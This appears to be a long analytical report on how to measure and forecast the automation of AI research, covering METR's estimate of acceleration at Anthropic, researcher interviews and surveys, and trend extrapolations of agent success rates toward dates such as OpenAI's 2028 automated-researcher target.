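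Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff between 12 August and 29 October to get an outside view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to identify the causes of a lab's progress. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After accounting for other uncertainties, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

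METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI's part of it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, assuming that the contributions add up.

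The contributions of AI and other inputs may not add up to the total gain. Suppose a team can set up ten experiments a week and has enough chips to run ten. Agents then let it set up 30, and new chips let it run 30. With only the agents or only the new chips, the team would still run ten, so the whole gain of 20 experiments could be credited to either one. Even perfect records would not produce a single correct percentage for AI in this case. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the researcher whose idea worked only after Codex suggested a change.

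Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speed-up also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmark scores were analysed, and that including other labs' models lowered it to 1.4. This drop fits Naam's view that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already found.

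According to Naam's summary, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of it came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a lab can spend more on staff, data and small experiments without enlarging its training runs any faster.

New research methods can speed up progress as well. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capabilities and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models arrived in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they explain the earlier acceleration better than the one since October 2025. A similar advance in the past year could still have produced the recent gains, whether a person or an AI thought of it.

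Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic have risen quickly, partly because later ones include newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5x in the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 report, and then 1.9x from METR. He points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The case for a sustained acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

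Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

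The September finding may therefore already be out of date, but a central estimate of 1.9, with an interval that includes 1.5, doesn't show that progress has doubled. METR's central estimates would fall slightly short if the wording required AI alone to double the pace, but would come very close if it required AI only to be a plausible main cause of a doubling.

### Fourteen ways to measure automation

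Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of 14 metrics in March 2026, since no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Five come from experiments, two from surveys, three from companies' day-to-day operations and four from organisational data such as spending. Several would help separate AI's contribution from other causes, though each has weaknesses.

| Metric | What it could show | What else could affect it |
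|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Progress that doesn't come from larger training runs | More staff or better data |
| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | How much AI changes performance on the same tasks | Tasks that are tidier than real research |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work they have handed over | New priorities or a reorganisation |
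| Number of researchers and their performance | Whether a lab needs fewer people | Hiring for unrelated reasons |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Higher chip prices or larger models |
| Surveys on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences what the lab does next | Faulty memory or differing definitions |

The first metric, the compute needed to reach a given score, rules out the most obvious rival explanation for a gain, which is that the lab bought more chips for the final training run. If reaching a certain score took 10²⁴ operations last year and takes 4 × 10²³ this year, the required compute has fallen by 60%, which makes training 2.5 times as efficient. More chips can still contribute indirectly, because researchers can use them to run experiments that help them find the improvements.

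Trials come closest to isolating the effect of AI because they change who does the work and hold the task fixed. They are expensive because a lab must recruit skilled people and design rules for how they work with the agents. A trial of a few hours or days also can't show what happens to a research programme over a year. To measure that directly, a lab would need to run two similar research groups, give agents to only one, and compare the models they produced, which no company competing at the frontier has much reason to do.

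Staffing and spending are easier to record but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues treat a falling number of researchers as a possible sign of automation, yet OpenAI hired more safety researchers while its agents were completing more tasks. Combining metrics can help. For example, if the compute needed for a fixed score fell faster than before while staff, data budgets and experimental compute grew at their usual rates, AI assistance would be a much more likely explanation.

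### What outsiders cannot check

Companies choose what to count, how to classify it and when to publish it. They have reason to exaggerate their results, because automated research attracts investors, and reason to understate them, because rapid self-improvement attracts regulators. Readers can't tell from a published success rate how many other measures a company left out. They also can't inspect the tasks that a classifier marked as successful, or ask researchers about ideas that failed.

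Outside assessors can correct some of this, but only if they can publish their evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to take the 80% estimate largely on trust. METR does not accept payment for its work, according to AP, though AI companies give it access to their models.

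Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. Officials would then have better evidence than the public, but industry-wide totals would not let anyone outside government check a particular lab's claim.

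Even access to every internal record would leave it unclear how fast AI is progressing on messier work. METR warns that the benchmarks behind its estimate mostly contain well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, so progress may be slower on less clearly defined tasks.

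## What lab and academic researchers say in interviews and surveys

Lab researchers can see records that outsiders can't, and they tend to expect more from automation than academics do. The fullest account of this difference comes from the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. About one in seven of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

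| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Current frontier lab researchers | 7 |
| Former frontier lab researchers | 4 |
| Academics (three professors, one postdoctoral fellow, five PhD students) | 9 |
| Other companies | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 2 |

Most participants (17) described the same route, in which AI systems become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and eventually run whole research cycles by themselves. They disagreed about how hard this would be. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path and expected steady improvements to be enough. The academics' answers varied more, and they more often saw major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. The former lab researchers had mixed views.

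The groups' views overlapped more than this suggests. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked elsewhere. One lab researcher expected automation to arrive gradually rather than suddenly. Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and at least four of them must have been academics.

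Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample was not random. Some of those contacts came from a training programme in AI safety research. The academics had therefore probably thought more about automated research than most academics, and the lab researchers may have been unusually worried about it.

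With groups this small, a large difference can also arise by chance. Suppose six of the seven current lab researchers and three of the nine academics saw a clear path. Randomly assigning those nine "clear path" answers among the 16 people would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

How the answers were sorted adds another uncertainty. One researcher read the transcripts and developed the themes alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. For the charts that compare the groups, Claude assigned each participant to a category. The paper's example prompt, which concerns whether labs will release their best models, included the type of organisation the participant worked for. If the prompt about the path to automation also included it, Claude could have read an ambiguous answer as sceptical partly because it came from an academic, a risk that leaving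 out the employer would have removed.

### A search and a paradigm shift

Few participants said what they would count as successful research, but two academics came close. One, a professor, described AI research as an enormous search over the choices that affect a model, such as its hyperparameters and training methods. The professor said that with enough computing power, an AI system could try these choices, measure the results and keep improving. This account implicitly uses model improvement as the test of success. The professor concluded about automating a PhD student's work, "I don't see any obstacle".

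The other, a PhD student, was thinking of ideas that change the direction of a field. The student doubted that current language models could produce them, partly because such ideas demand more intelligence than ordinary brainstorming and partly because they are hard to evaluate, since nobody can tell in advance which idea will turn out to be a paradigm shift. The student added that many research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few, and models tend to learn what is typical in their training data.

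Yet the same student was optimistic about measurable improvements. Asked about milestones, the student mentioned AI systems finding ways to make pretraining significantly more efficient, and expected this within one or two years, or by about September 2027. OpenAI's pretraining researchers have since credited Codex with some help on ideas, but didn't say how much those ideas improved efficiency.

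The student's two answers are the best evidence in the interviews that the choice of criterion matters. Both came from one person, so workplace, career incentives and access to models can't explain the difference between them. But the answers also differ in difficulty, because a paradigm shift is a far higher standard than publishable novelty and hardly any accepted papers meet it. The student's other milestone also combines the two criteria, since it requires an AI system to propose a new post-training paradigm and verify that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

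Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder to automate. Many called the missing ability creativity or research taste. But two thought that AI systems can already generate plenty of ideas, and that the bottleneck is telling the good ones from the bad.

If models lack creativity, cheaper experiments won't help much, but if they lack a way to validate ideas, a reliable small-scale test could compensate for poor taste, because the system could try everything and keep what works. A lab researcher said that models must be able to evaluate and rank their own answers before they can improve themselves, and that once they can, human time stops being a constraint. A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models became better at judging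 ideas in fields whose papers they had not trained on.

### Rival explanations of the divide

One explanation Field and colleagues give for the divide between labs and universities is first-hand experience. One participant said that people inside the labs remember what models could do two and four years ago, and the arguments for why progress would stop, which turned out to be false. If this is the main cause, academics should become less sceptical as they use better models. But they may not get access to them, as 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

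Public evidence has changed a good deal since the 2025 interviews. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems that assist with or carry out major parts of AI development. Google, for example, reports using AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas. The paper also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

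Academic culture is another possible cause. The field has a long history of unfulfilled promises, and peer review rewards finding faults. The professor who saw no obstacle to automation also said that academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. One participant said that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage an academic's reputation, while a lab researcher said that lab leaders encourage such discussions. Some academics may therefore have thought less about the subject, or learned to sound more doubtful than they are.

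Researchers who believe strongly in rapid progress often leave academia for a lab, which would produce a divide between the two groups even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind. Lab researchers also have financial reasons to stay optimistic, since labs depend on investors. The four former lab researchers have worked in a lab but no longer have the same incentives, and their views are mixed. This suggests that lab experience alone doesn't make people optimistic, but the test is rough because people who doubt a lab's plans may be more likely to leave it.

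Some of the apparent difference between academics and lab researchers could also be regional, if the academics came from more countries. Participants familiar with research in China and Europe described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion.

None of these explanations concerns what counts as successful research. Field and colleagues did not test whether how people define success contributes to the divide, so that explanation is an inference. It is plausible because someone who pictures research as a measurable search can see more clearly how to automate it than someone who pictures a new paradigm. The professor and the student both fit this explanation.

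The wording of the interviews is evidence against the idea that academics and lab researchers disagreed because they applied different criteria. Field and colleagues told all participants that the questions were about AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", which is close to the model improvement criterion. If academics were still more sceptical after hearing this definition, either they kept a different idea of research in mind or something other than the criterion divided the groups.

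A survey could separate these possibilities by randomly giving each researcher one of two questions: when will an AI system be able to cut the compute needed to train a large model by 10%, or when will it be able to write a paper that a leading conference accepts? Both questions would specify a project that takes a skilled person three months, so that the tasks were equally long. If the criterion causes the divide, lab and academic researchers should give similar answers to the same question. If culture or experience causes it, academics should be more sceptical on both.

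Such a survey would need many more people than an interview study. Suppose 60% of lab researchers and 40% of academics expect success within five years on one version of the question, and the gap disappears on the other. Detecting that change with 80% power would take about 190 people in each of the four combinations of workplace and question version, or about 750 in total, half of them from labs.

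### What earlier interviews add

Owen interviewed eight researchers in 2024, a year before Field and colleagues. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two were graduate students, two worked on open-source models and one was at a start-up. Their forecasts for the next five years differed widely:

- Two expected coding assistants to improve but to have only a modest effect on AI research. One of them called a 20–50% rise in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit.
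- Four expected assistants to become more helpful, with few tasks fully automated.
- Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their own work.

Two years into the five-year period, agents at OpenAI complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, according to the company's figures, so the two most optimistic of the eight people look closest to being right. Eight is too few to compare by employer, but all of them agreed that automation would begin with engineering and that humans would still do most of the work of forming hypotheses and interpreting results during those five years.

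The full account of these interviews, Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), links this order partly to verification. It classes debugging as one of the easier tasks because the result is easier to verify, so an agent's reliability matters less. Interpreting results is harder, partly because it requires high reliability. One participant described asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and being told that it had failed, without knowing whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. This is a problem for model improvement as well as novelty, because a score doesn't measure the value of an idea if the agent coded it incorrectly.

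A task with a clear target can still be hard to automate. The participant who suggested telling an agent to raise a score from 75% to 80% gave it as an example of work that would be harder to automate, because the agent has to decide how to do it. The same participant named novelty as an obstacle, meaning methods for very large models that nobody has tried before. This differs from a reviewer's use of the word, because here someone has to invent a method if no existing one works at the required scale.

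Participants with different forecasts also tended to want different kinds of evidence. The two most optimistic participants clearly favoured testing agents on research tasks. The two pessimists were the most emphatic about instead measuring how much AI tools increase a researcher's productivity. Optimists may trust agent tests because they expect agents to pass them, or they may be optimistic because the tests match their picture of research. It is unclear from the interviews which explanation is right, but people who disagree about the future may also disagree about what evidence would settle the question.

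Owen showed the participants two such tests. In one, an agent has to replace part of a model with a more efficient version, train the model further and report how well it performs. In the other, the agent has to fix an error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight thought an AI system that could do this work would automate a significant part of AI research. The other two objected that real research is more open-ended. One of them wanted a test where the code gives the wrong answer without an error message, a problem that would be harder to notice and more useful to solve.

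Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They asked what would happen after the labs had automated everything, and told interviewees to imagine that each employee at their company had been replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power for experiments grew at the usual rate.

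The five expected AI progress to speed up by far less than 900 times, mainly because experiments would still take time to run. A simple calculation shows how strong this limit could be. If a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and the copies do everything else 900 times as fast, the speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / 900)

The project goes twice as fast with w = 0.5, and only about 20 times as fast even with w = 0.05. The copies could speed it up further by designing experiments that need less computing power, but the five researchers disagreed sharply about how much this would help. The table compares their estimates. The overall speed-ups are the years that progress would normally take divided by the years each researcher expected it to take in the scenario.

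| Researcher | Overall speed-up of AI progress | Gain from running experiments at smaller scale where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | More than from eliminating all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15–20% |

All five people came from the same kind of workplace and were estimating the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so a difference in criterion can't explain the gap between 1.5 and 20. Much of their disagreement was about the check itself. One researcher warned that many small experiments have limited value if the results don't hold at larger scale. For instance, training a model on human feedback might not improve GPT-2 although it works on GPT-4.

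All five interviewees came from Forethought's professional contacts, and the report says their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Because the group included no academics, the interviews can't show a divide between labs and universities.

### Survey questions sorted by criterion

Surveys reach many more people than interviews but collect less detail from each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports forecasts collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted replied. Respondents estimated when various tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. Three of the tasks concern AI research directly.

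| Task for an AI system | What counts as success | Nearest criterion | Forecast for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | A better score on a benchmark chosen in advance | Model improvement | By 2028 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference | Meeting the standards of an established reproducibility challenge | Neither, since it tests soundness without novelty | 2035 |
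| Study a given research question and write a paper | Quality that a leading conference could accept | Publishable novelty | 2042 |

Respondents expected AI to be able to fine-tune a model at least 14 years before it could write a publishable paper, but the difference in criteria can't explain the whole gap. Fine-tuning is routine work that a competent engineer might finish in an afternoon, whereas a paper can take months. Replicating a study and writing a new one are closer in size, so the seven years between those forecasts are a better, though still rough, estimate of the delay added by requiring new and significant results. Each respondent saw only four of the survey's 39 tasks, so the two forecasts came mostly from different people.

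Later events support this order. The agents in *PostTrainBench* have already done the first task. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues set a task close to the third, and both main attempts failed. *Tempest* doesn't qualify as the third task either, because people helped with it and the survey question allows no human input after the initial description.

These dates are not medians in the usual sense. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to them, F(t), that gives the person's probability of success by year t. They then averaged the curves of all N people:

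average probability by year t = (1/N) × Σ F(t)

The published date is the year when this average reaches 50%. If three people put the chance of success within ten years at 80%, 60% and 10%, the average is 50% and the published forecast is ten years, although two of the three thought success by then was more likely than not. Adamczewski points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

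Grace and colleagues' wording had an even larger effect. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents gave the number of years until various probabilities, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and their forecast reached 50% after 34. Combining the two versions gave 2047 for every task, but a similar question about every occupation gave 2116. The seven-year gap between the forecasts for replicating a paper and writing one is small compared with these differences, though comparing those two forecasts is somewhat safer because both questions used the same format and the same definition of feasibility.

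Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher. This question combines both criteria, because some AI researchers improve models, some write papers and many do both. Owen notes that individual predictions range from years to centuries. Among respondents who named years for given probabilities, the typical predicted date was about 22 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in a similar survey in 2022, while the date for truck drivers barely moved. Forecasts that change this much in a little over a year are a poor guide to when automation will happen.

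The respondents were less sceptical about what would follow automation than the academics in the later interviews appear to have been. Grace and colleagues described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent thought there was roughly an even chance (41–60%) that this was broadly correct, as did the median respondent in 2016 and 2022. The question was conditional on research being automated, though, and many of the interviewed academics saw obstacles to automating it.

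The survey offers little evidence of a divide between industry and academia. Grace and colleagues asked how advanced AI would affect humanity, and the two groups gave similar answers. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, and for an extremely bad one it was 5% in both. This comparison does not cover when AI will automate research. "Industry" also includes many companies that do not train frontier models, and people who worked in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

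### Forecasters who watch the field

Other surveys include people who forecast AI progress but may not work on it. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of prediction. It asked them to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI systems matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Neither the condition nor the outcome involves publication.

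The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study with the same threefold threshold. Forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. So even assuming AI was better at these projects, they thought progress would probably speed up by less than a factor of three. The report suggests why, noting that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm really improved a model.

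The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a larger panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one of these surveys, which asked how the growing use of AI would affect AI research and the leading companies. The institute designed the questions around one mechanism, in which AI-driven improvements in AI development lead to an explosion of capabilities. As in the METR pilot, the outcome that matters is how much the systems improve, whether or not anyone publishes the research.

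The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how its panel answered a question in April and May 2026 about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact than they had about nine months earlier. Field and colleagues held their interviews near the start of that period, so their participants may have changed their minds too. But a larger expected impact doesn't have to mean faster automation of research, because AI could also affect the country more through wider use of existing systems.

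## How the choice of criterion changes a forecast date

Survey respondents name a year directly, and nobody can check how they arrived at it. Other forecasters extend a trend, which requires a score measured repeatedly in the same way, a rule for continuing it, and a threshold at which they would call research automated. The model improvement criterion produces such scores all the time, while the publishable novelty criterion produces occasional expert verdicts, which are much harder to extend.

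### From a success rate to a date

OpenAI's figures for research tasks of four to eight hours make a simple example. By the company's own estimate, agents completed 13% of these tasks without help in March 2026 and 35% in October. A straight line through the two percentages would pass 100% in the summer of 2028, which is impossible. A common solution is to convert each success rate, p, to log-odds:

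log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero when p is 50%, and they can rise forever as p approaches 100%. A straight line in log-odds therefore becomes an S-shaped curve in p, which flattens as it nears the top. The three values needed here are:

- March 2026: ln(0.13 / 0.87) = −1.90
- October 2026: ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62
- a threshold of 90%: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The log-odds rose by 1.28 in seven months, or 0.183 a month. At that rate, the further rise of 2.82 needed to reach 90% would take 2.82 / 0.183 = 15.4 months, which puts the date around January 2028.

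This is an illustration and shouldn't be read as a forecast. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it gives no hint of its own error. January 2028 is also close to OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, but that means little because the 90% threshold is arbitrary. A threshold of 80% would give September 2027, and one of 99% would give early 2029. The calculation also makes three assumptions:

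- **The mix of tasks stays the same.** OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If agents would have completed only 22% of the tasks in October on March's mix, about half of the rise in log-odds came from easier work.
- **Growth continues.** The median researcher's daily use of agents cost $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, according to iXBT. Another 15 months of growth at that rate would bring it to more than $3 million per researcher per day. Any part of the rise in success that depends on heavier use will have to slow down.
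- **Task success stands in for model improvement.** An agent could complete 90% of its assignments while people still decided which assignments were worth giving.

Small changes to the figures move the date by months, and a change in the task mix moves it by years.

| Success rates used | Date at which the line reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| 13% and 35%, as published | January 2028 |
| 11% and 37% | October 2027 |
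| 15% and 33% | June 2028 |
| 13% and 22%, allowing for easier tasks | December 2029 |
| 23% and 46%, the published rates for two-to-four-hour tasks | February 2028 |

The last row shows a problem with extrapolating both trends. Success on the shorter tasks is rising more slowly in log-odds, so the two lines cross in late 2027, after which agents would succeed more often on long tasks than on short ones. Few people would expect this, so at least one of the slopes probably won't last.

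### Longer series of measurements

A series lasting several years would be safer to extend than two points, but most benchmarks don't last that long. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon learn to do very well on a new test, and their scores can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement. METR addressed this by combining tasks from three benchmarks and rating each by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years.

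The paper claims that even if these lengths were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to agents that do days or weeks of software work. A factor of ten is only log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at that pace, so errors in the current level have a fairly small effect on the date.

Errors in the slope matter much more. Naam gives a time horizon of about four hours, at 80% success, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is seven doublings away. Agents would reach that horizon in early 2030 if it doubled every seven months, or in late 2027 if it doubled every three months, which is roughly the pace since 2024.

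Naam estimates that benchmark trends overstate by a factor of 33 the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete at work. By itself, that gap would delay a forecast by only five doublings, or 15 months at the faster pace. His more serious objection is that the length of real tasks the agents can complete grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. However, four months is a short period, and he had to adjust OpenAI's data to make the comparison.

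OpenAI has also proposed a curve that measures model improvement more directly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), the company published how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time and called on other labs to do the same. Perplexity is another way to express the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.41 gives a perplexity of 11.1, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 11 equally likely tokens. OpenAI suggested using the curve to monitor the pace of progress, and it would suit that purpose. But we can't date the automation of research from the curve alone, because no level of perplexity corresponds to an automated researcher, and the curve would look the same whether people or agents had found the improvements.

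### Why the review record has no slope

Expert verdicts on AI-written research include a workshop acceptance in 2025, a conference acceptance for a paper that people had helped with, and the rejections in the 2026 shadow evaluations. These verdicts can't be plotted as a trend because the reviewers judged different kinds of work by different standards. Plotting them would make agents appear to have got worse since 2025, although the later models were much more capable.

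The two main shadow evaluations used the same method, but together they provide only one data point. With no successes in two attempts, the estimated log-odds of success are minus infinity, and the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from zero to 84%. A second round with two more papers would hardly help. Detecting a rise from 13% to 35%, as large as the one OpenAI reported, would take about 58 papers in each round for 80% power. At $3,000 of model use per paper, each round would cost about $174,000, not counting chips. The organisers would also have to find 58 teams willing to share the question behind an unpublished paper and grade an agent's answer.

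The only review scores in the record that show a rise come from Yamada and colleagues' AI reviewer, which scored papers higher when they were written with newer models. But that reviewer was lenient, and better writing could explain some of the rise.

Human reviewers also judge papers against a standard that changes over time, however many verdicts are collected. A loss of 2.4 on a fixed text means the same thing in 2028 as in 2026, whereas a paper submitted in 2028 has to add something to all the work published by then. If conferences continue to accept about a quarter of submissions, agents could improve enormously without their acceptance rate changing, provided that human authors, perhaps with agents of their own, improved as quickly.

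A forecaster who uses the novelty criterion has to rely mainly on judgement, so the forecast date could be too early or too late. The lack of a measured slope doesn't mean that agents are making no progress.

### Arriving sooner or only being easier to see

A check that is easy to run can change a forecast by bringing automation nearer, because developers can train agents against it and keep the ones that do best. It can also change the forecast just by making progress visible, without speeding it up.

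Suppose that agents will be able to do two kinds of research in 2030, and that researchers test one kind every month and never test the other. Forecasters might date the first kind quite accurately and, for lack of evidence, put the second in 2050. The 20-year gap would come entirely from the difference in testing. Now suppose a lab trains its agents on the monthly test, and they master the first kind of research in 2028. The real gap is now two years, but no one could tell from the forecasts alone how much of the 22-year difference between 2028 and 2050 was real.

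Developers use easy-to-run checks to speed up progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* attributes recent gains in mathematics and coding partly to training on verifiable feedback, but leaves open how widely this approach generalises.

In the 2025 Interconnects post *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, describes popular benchmarks as training goals for the labs. He says labs pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that closely resembles the benchmark questions. A steep rise in scores may then show only that many people worked on that benchmark. Lambert says he would be much more optimistic if models had made the same gains on tests that the labs hadn't targeted.

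To separate the effect of training on a check from more general progress, a lab could keep two sets of research tasks, both easy to score, and train its agents on only one. If the success rate rose at a similar pace on both sets, the ability would extend beyond the training tasks. If it rose only on the training set, extrapolating from that rise would predict a date for research in general that is much too early. Because the untrained tasks would also have to be easy to score, the experiment couldn't show how fast agents were improving at work with no clear measure of success.

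The same limitation applies to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which rests mostly on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also thought growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Lab researchers who watch losses and benchmark scores every week can extrapolate from the trends, which may be another reason they saw a clearer path to automation than academics did in the 2025 interviews.

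### What the forecast milestones require

Forecasts of automated research often sound alike but concern different events. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, so that models can improve step by step. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has given probabilities for an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

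The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones that include an automated coder, which can develop software almost entirely on its own, and SAR, the project's name for a system that fully automates AI research and development. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by Isshiki, the editor of a Japanese technology site, gives the dates from the project's December 2025 model.

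| Milestone | Date | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028, a company target | Model improvement, plus alignment work that is harder to measure |
| AI Futures Project's automated coder | May 2031, from the December 2025 model | Neither, since it concerns coding |
| AI Futures Project's superintelligence, far beyond human intelligence | July 2034, from the same model | Both, by implication |
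| Clark's successor built without people | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 | Model improvement |

None of these milestones requires a publication. The closest forecast for publishable novelty is from the 2023 survey, which gave 2042 as the date for an AI system that can write a paper good enough for a leading conference. That is 14 years after OpenAI's target, but the difference in criterion can't explain the whole gap. The respondents answered before research agents had achieved much, and they were predicting, whereas OpenAI was setting itself a goal.

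Novelty still matters to some of these milestones as a means of improving models. In a comment on Lambert's post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt explains that the project expects a superhuman AI researcher to outperform people at all AI research, including messy work on data and the discovery of new paradigms. A system that could only tune existing methods would not qualify. The new ideas would have to improve models, whether or not they were ever submitted for peer review.

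These milestones may differ more in how much human involvement they allow than in their criterion. OpenAI's automated researcher could meet its definition even if people chose every project, whereas Clark's milestone leaves nothing for people to do. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff told METR their research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work, which is much closer to OpenAI's milestone than to Clark's. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

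The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot while its milestones stayed roughly the same. Isshiki explains that the December 2025 model moved the main dates about four years later, partly because it included shortages of electricity and chips and delays in building data centres. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the project shortened its timelines again. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but says he disagrees with the project about SAR in 2027, which he gives a slightly under 50% chance. A swing of several years within 12 months suggests that even detailed models of progress leave the date very uncertain.

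### Whether verifiable progress is enough

Using any of these curves to forecast when research will be automated assumes that progress on measurable tasks will carry over to the rest of the work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write AI as Normal Technology, doubt that it will, except for narrow tasks such as improving efficiency. They add that new obstacles may appear. For example, developers recognised the importance of high-quality training environments only after these had proved useful.

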